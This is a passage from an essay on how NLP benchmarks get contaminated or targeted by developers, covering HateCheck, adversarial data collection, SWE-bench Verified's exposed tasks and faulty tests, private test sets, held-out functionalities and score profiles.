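Vidgen and colleagues warned that this comparison might not be fully independent. In the second round, they had given the annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests similar ones. Two of the researchers had also helped write HateCheck. They found no exact copies of its cases among their 41,255 texts, but 21 matched when they ignored capitalization and punctuation. Even if the model had memorized all 21, that would explain only about half a point of the 35-point gain. The similar weaknesses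 are a more serious concern because they would make HateCheck resemble the "seen" row in the BELUGA table.

Other results suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than it looks from the HateCheck figures. Annotators fooled the first model with 54.7% of their texts and the last with 27.7%, even though they had become more skilled. On the final round's test set, half of which was written by people who wrote none of the training texts, the model's score rose from 60.9 to 76.0. This score isn't directly comparable with the 95%, because it gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight and the texts were harder. It is still a better guide to how well the model would work against people trying to get past it.

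### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified as a useful measure of coding ability. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of automatic tests. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI's audit had found two faults. Leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which can raise the pass rate without any gain in skill. At least 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) also had tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers the pass rate of a skilled model. OpenAI had audited tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Faulty tests can give an extra advantage to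 models that have seen the answers, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects an equally good alternative. But faulty tests would have distorted the results even if nobody had competed on the benchmark, so only the exposure fits the argument that a score makes the tests a target. Even the exposure may be accidental, since the problems come from public software that AI developers collect as training data anyway.

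### Private and renewed cases

Keeping the test cases or their labels private is the usual defense against exposure. For four of the nine GLUE tasks, Wang and colleagues used labels that had never been public. They also limited each user to two submissions a day so that developers couldn't tune their systems to the hidden answers.

The limit is necessary because developers can learn a little about the hidden test from every published score. Suppose a developer submits 60 versions in a month to a private test with 1,000 questions, and all of them have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best result would be about 83% by chance. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but a developer who reports only the best result would still benefit from each extra attempt.

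Keeping test cases private also protects only the cases themselves, and the BELUGA results suggest that this is not enough. The reading model that passed 98% of the suite had never seen those particular cases. If developers know that a private test uses the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", they can generate thousands of similar sentences for training. Changing the wording is a better check. Wongso and colleagues did this with a public template to see whether GPT-6 Luna looked less biased on the original than on the reworded version.

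Writing new test cases is a stronger safeguard, because developers can't prepare for sentences that nobody has written yet. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues found that annotators were reusing sentence patterns and changing only the group. This made the texts easy for the model, so the researchers banned such templates. The model also did substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work it hadn't been trained on, so new cases are a harder test when they come from new writers.

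However, scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The final model scored 92.0 on the first round's test set and 76.0 on the last round's, a difference that reflects the texts more than the model. New cases that concentrate on current failures can also miss old skills that a model has lost, as Bowman and Dahl point out about filtering. They suggest using a conventional benchmark to track progress and running occasional adversarial competitions to find new faults.

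### Held-out functionalities

Testing a model on functionalities that it never trained on addresses the weakness of private cases. This takes a lot of computation if researchers have to retrain the model for every functionality they leave out. The HateCheck study used 29 splits for functionalities, 11 for capabilities and seven for groups, for a total of 47 per starting model. Outsiders can't run such a test on a commercial system.

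A suite's publisher could get a similar result by keeping some functionalities secret. If a new version of a system improves by 20 points on the public part and not at all on the secret part, its developers have probably targeted the public tests. The publisher should compare changes in the scores rather than the scores themselves, since the secret tests may be harder. Naming a secret functionality in a published result lets developers target it in the next version, so the publisher would need to keep adding new ones.

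The result depends on what is held out. The suite for duplicate questions has one functionality for relations that work both ways ("Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?") and another for relations that don't ("Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?"). Both pairs have the same form, but only the first are duplicates. A model trained on only one of these functionalities can learn to give that form a fixed label, and will then get the other entirely wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models could do better on such functionalities when the whole capability was missing from training, because they had no chance to learn the shortcut. Holding out a whole capability therefore better tests what a model can do without training on similar cases, while holding out half of a contrasting pair is good for exposing shortcuts.

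### Profiles without a total

Publishers can also weaken the incentive to compete by releasing every pass rate without a total, though anyone can still average the rates themselves. Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck for diagnosis, but Vidgen and colleagues featured the rise from 60% to 95% prominently in their introduction. Later in the paper, they repeated the warning that good results on HateCheck show only that a model lacks particular weaknesses.

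A profile also makes it easier to leave out bad results. Most researchers didn't report the separate Winogender result, so it did little to make them confront gender bias. Bowman and Dahl consider instead giving researchers only an aggregate score that includes the bias tests, without an exact breakdown. Nobody could then leave out the bias result, but developers would lose the detail they need to find and fix the fault.

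Leaving out the aggregate score doesn't stop developers from training on the tests. BELUGA's models learned from individual cases, and would have whether or not anyone averaged the results. An aggregate score adds a reward for training on the tests, and the size of that reward depends on which tests the score includes. A publisher could release the full profile for the public functionalities and rank systems only on secret ones. Developers would still have the detail they need for repairs, but they could move up the ranking only if the repairs also helped on behaviors they hadn't seen.
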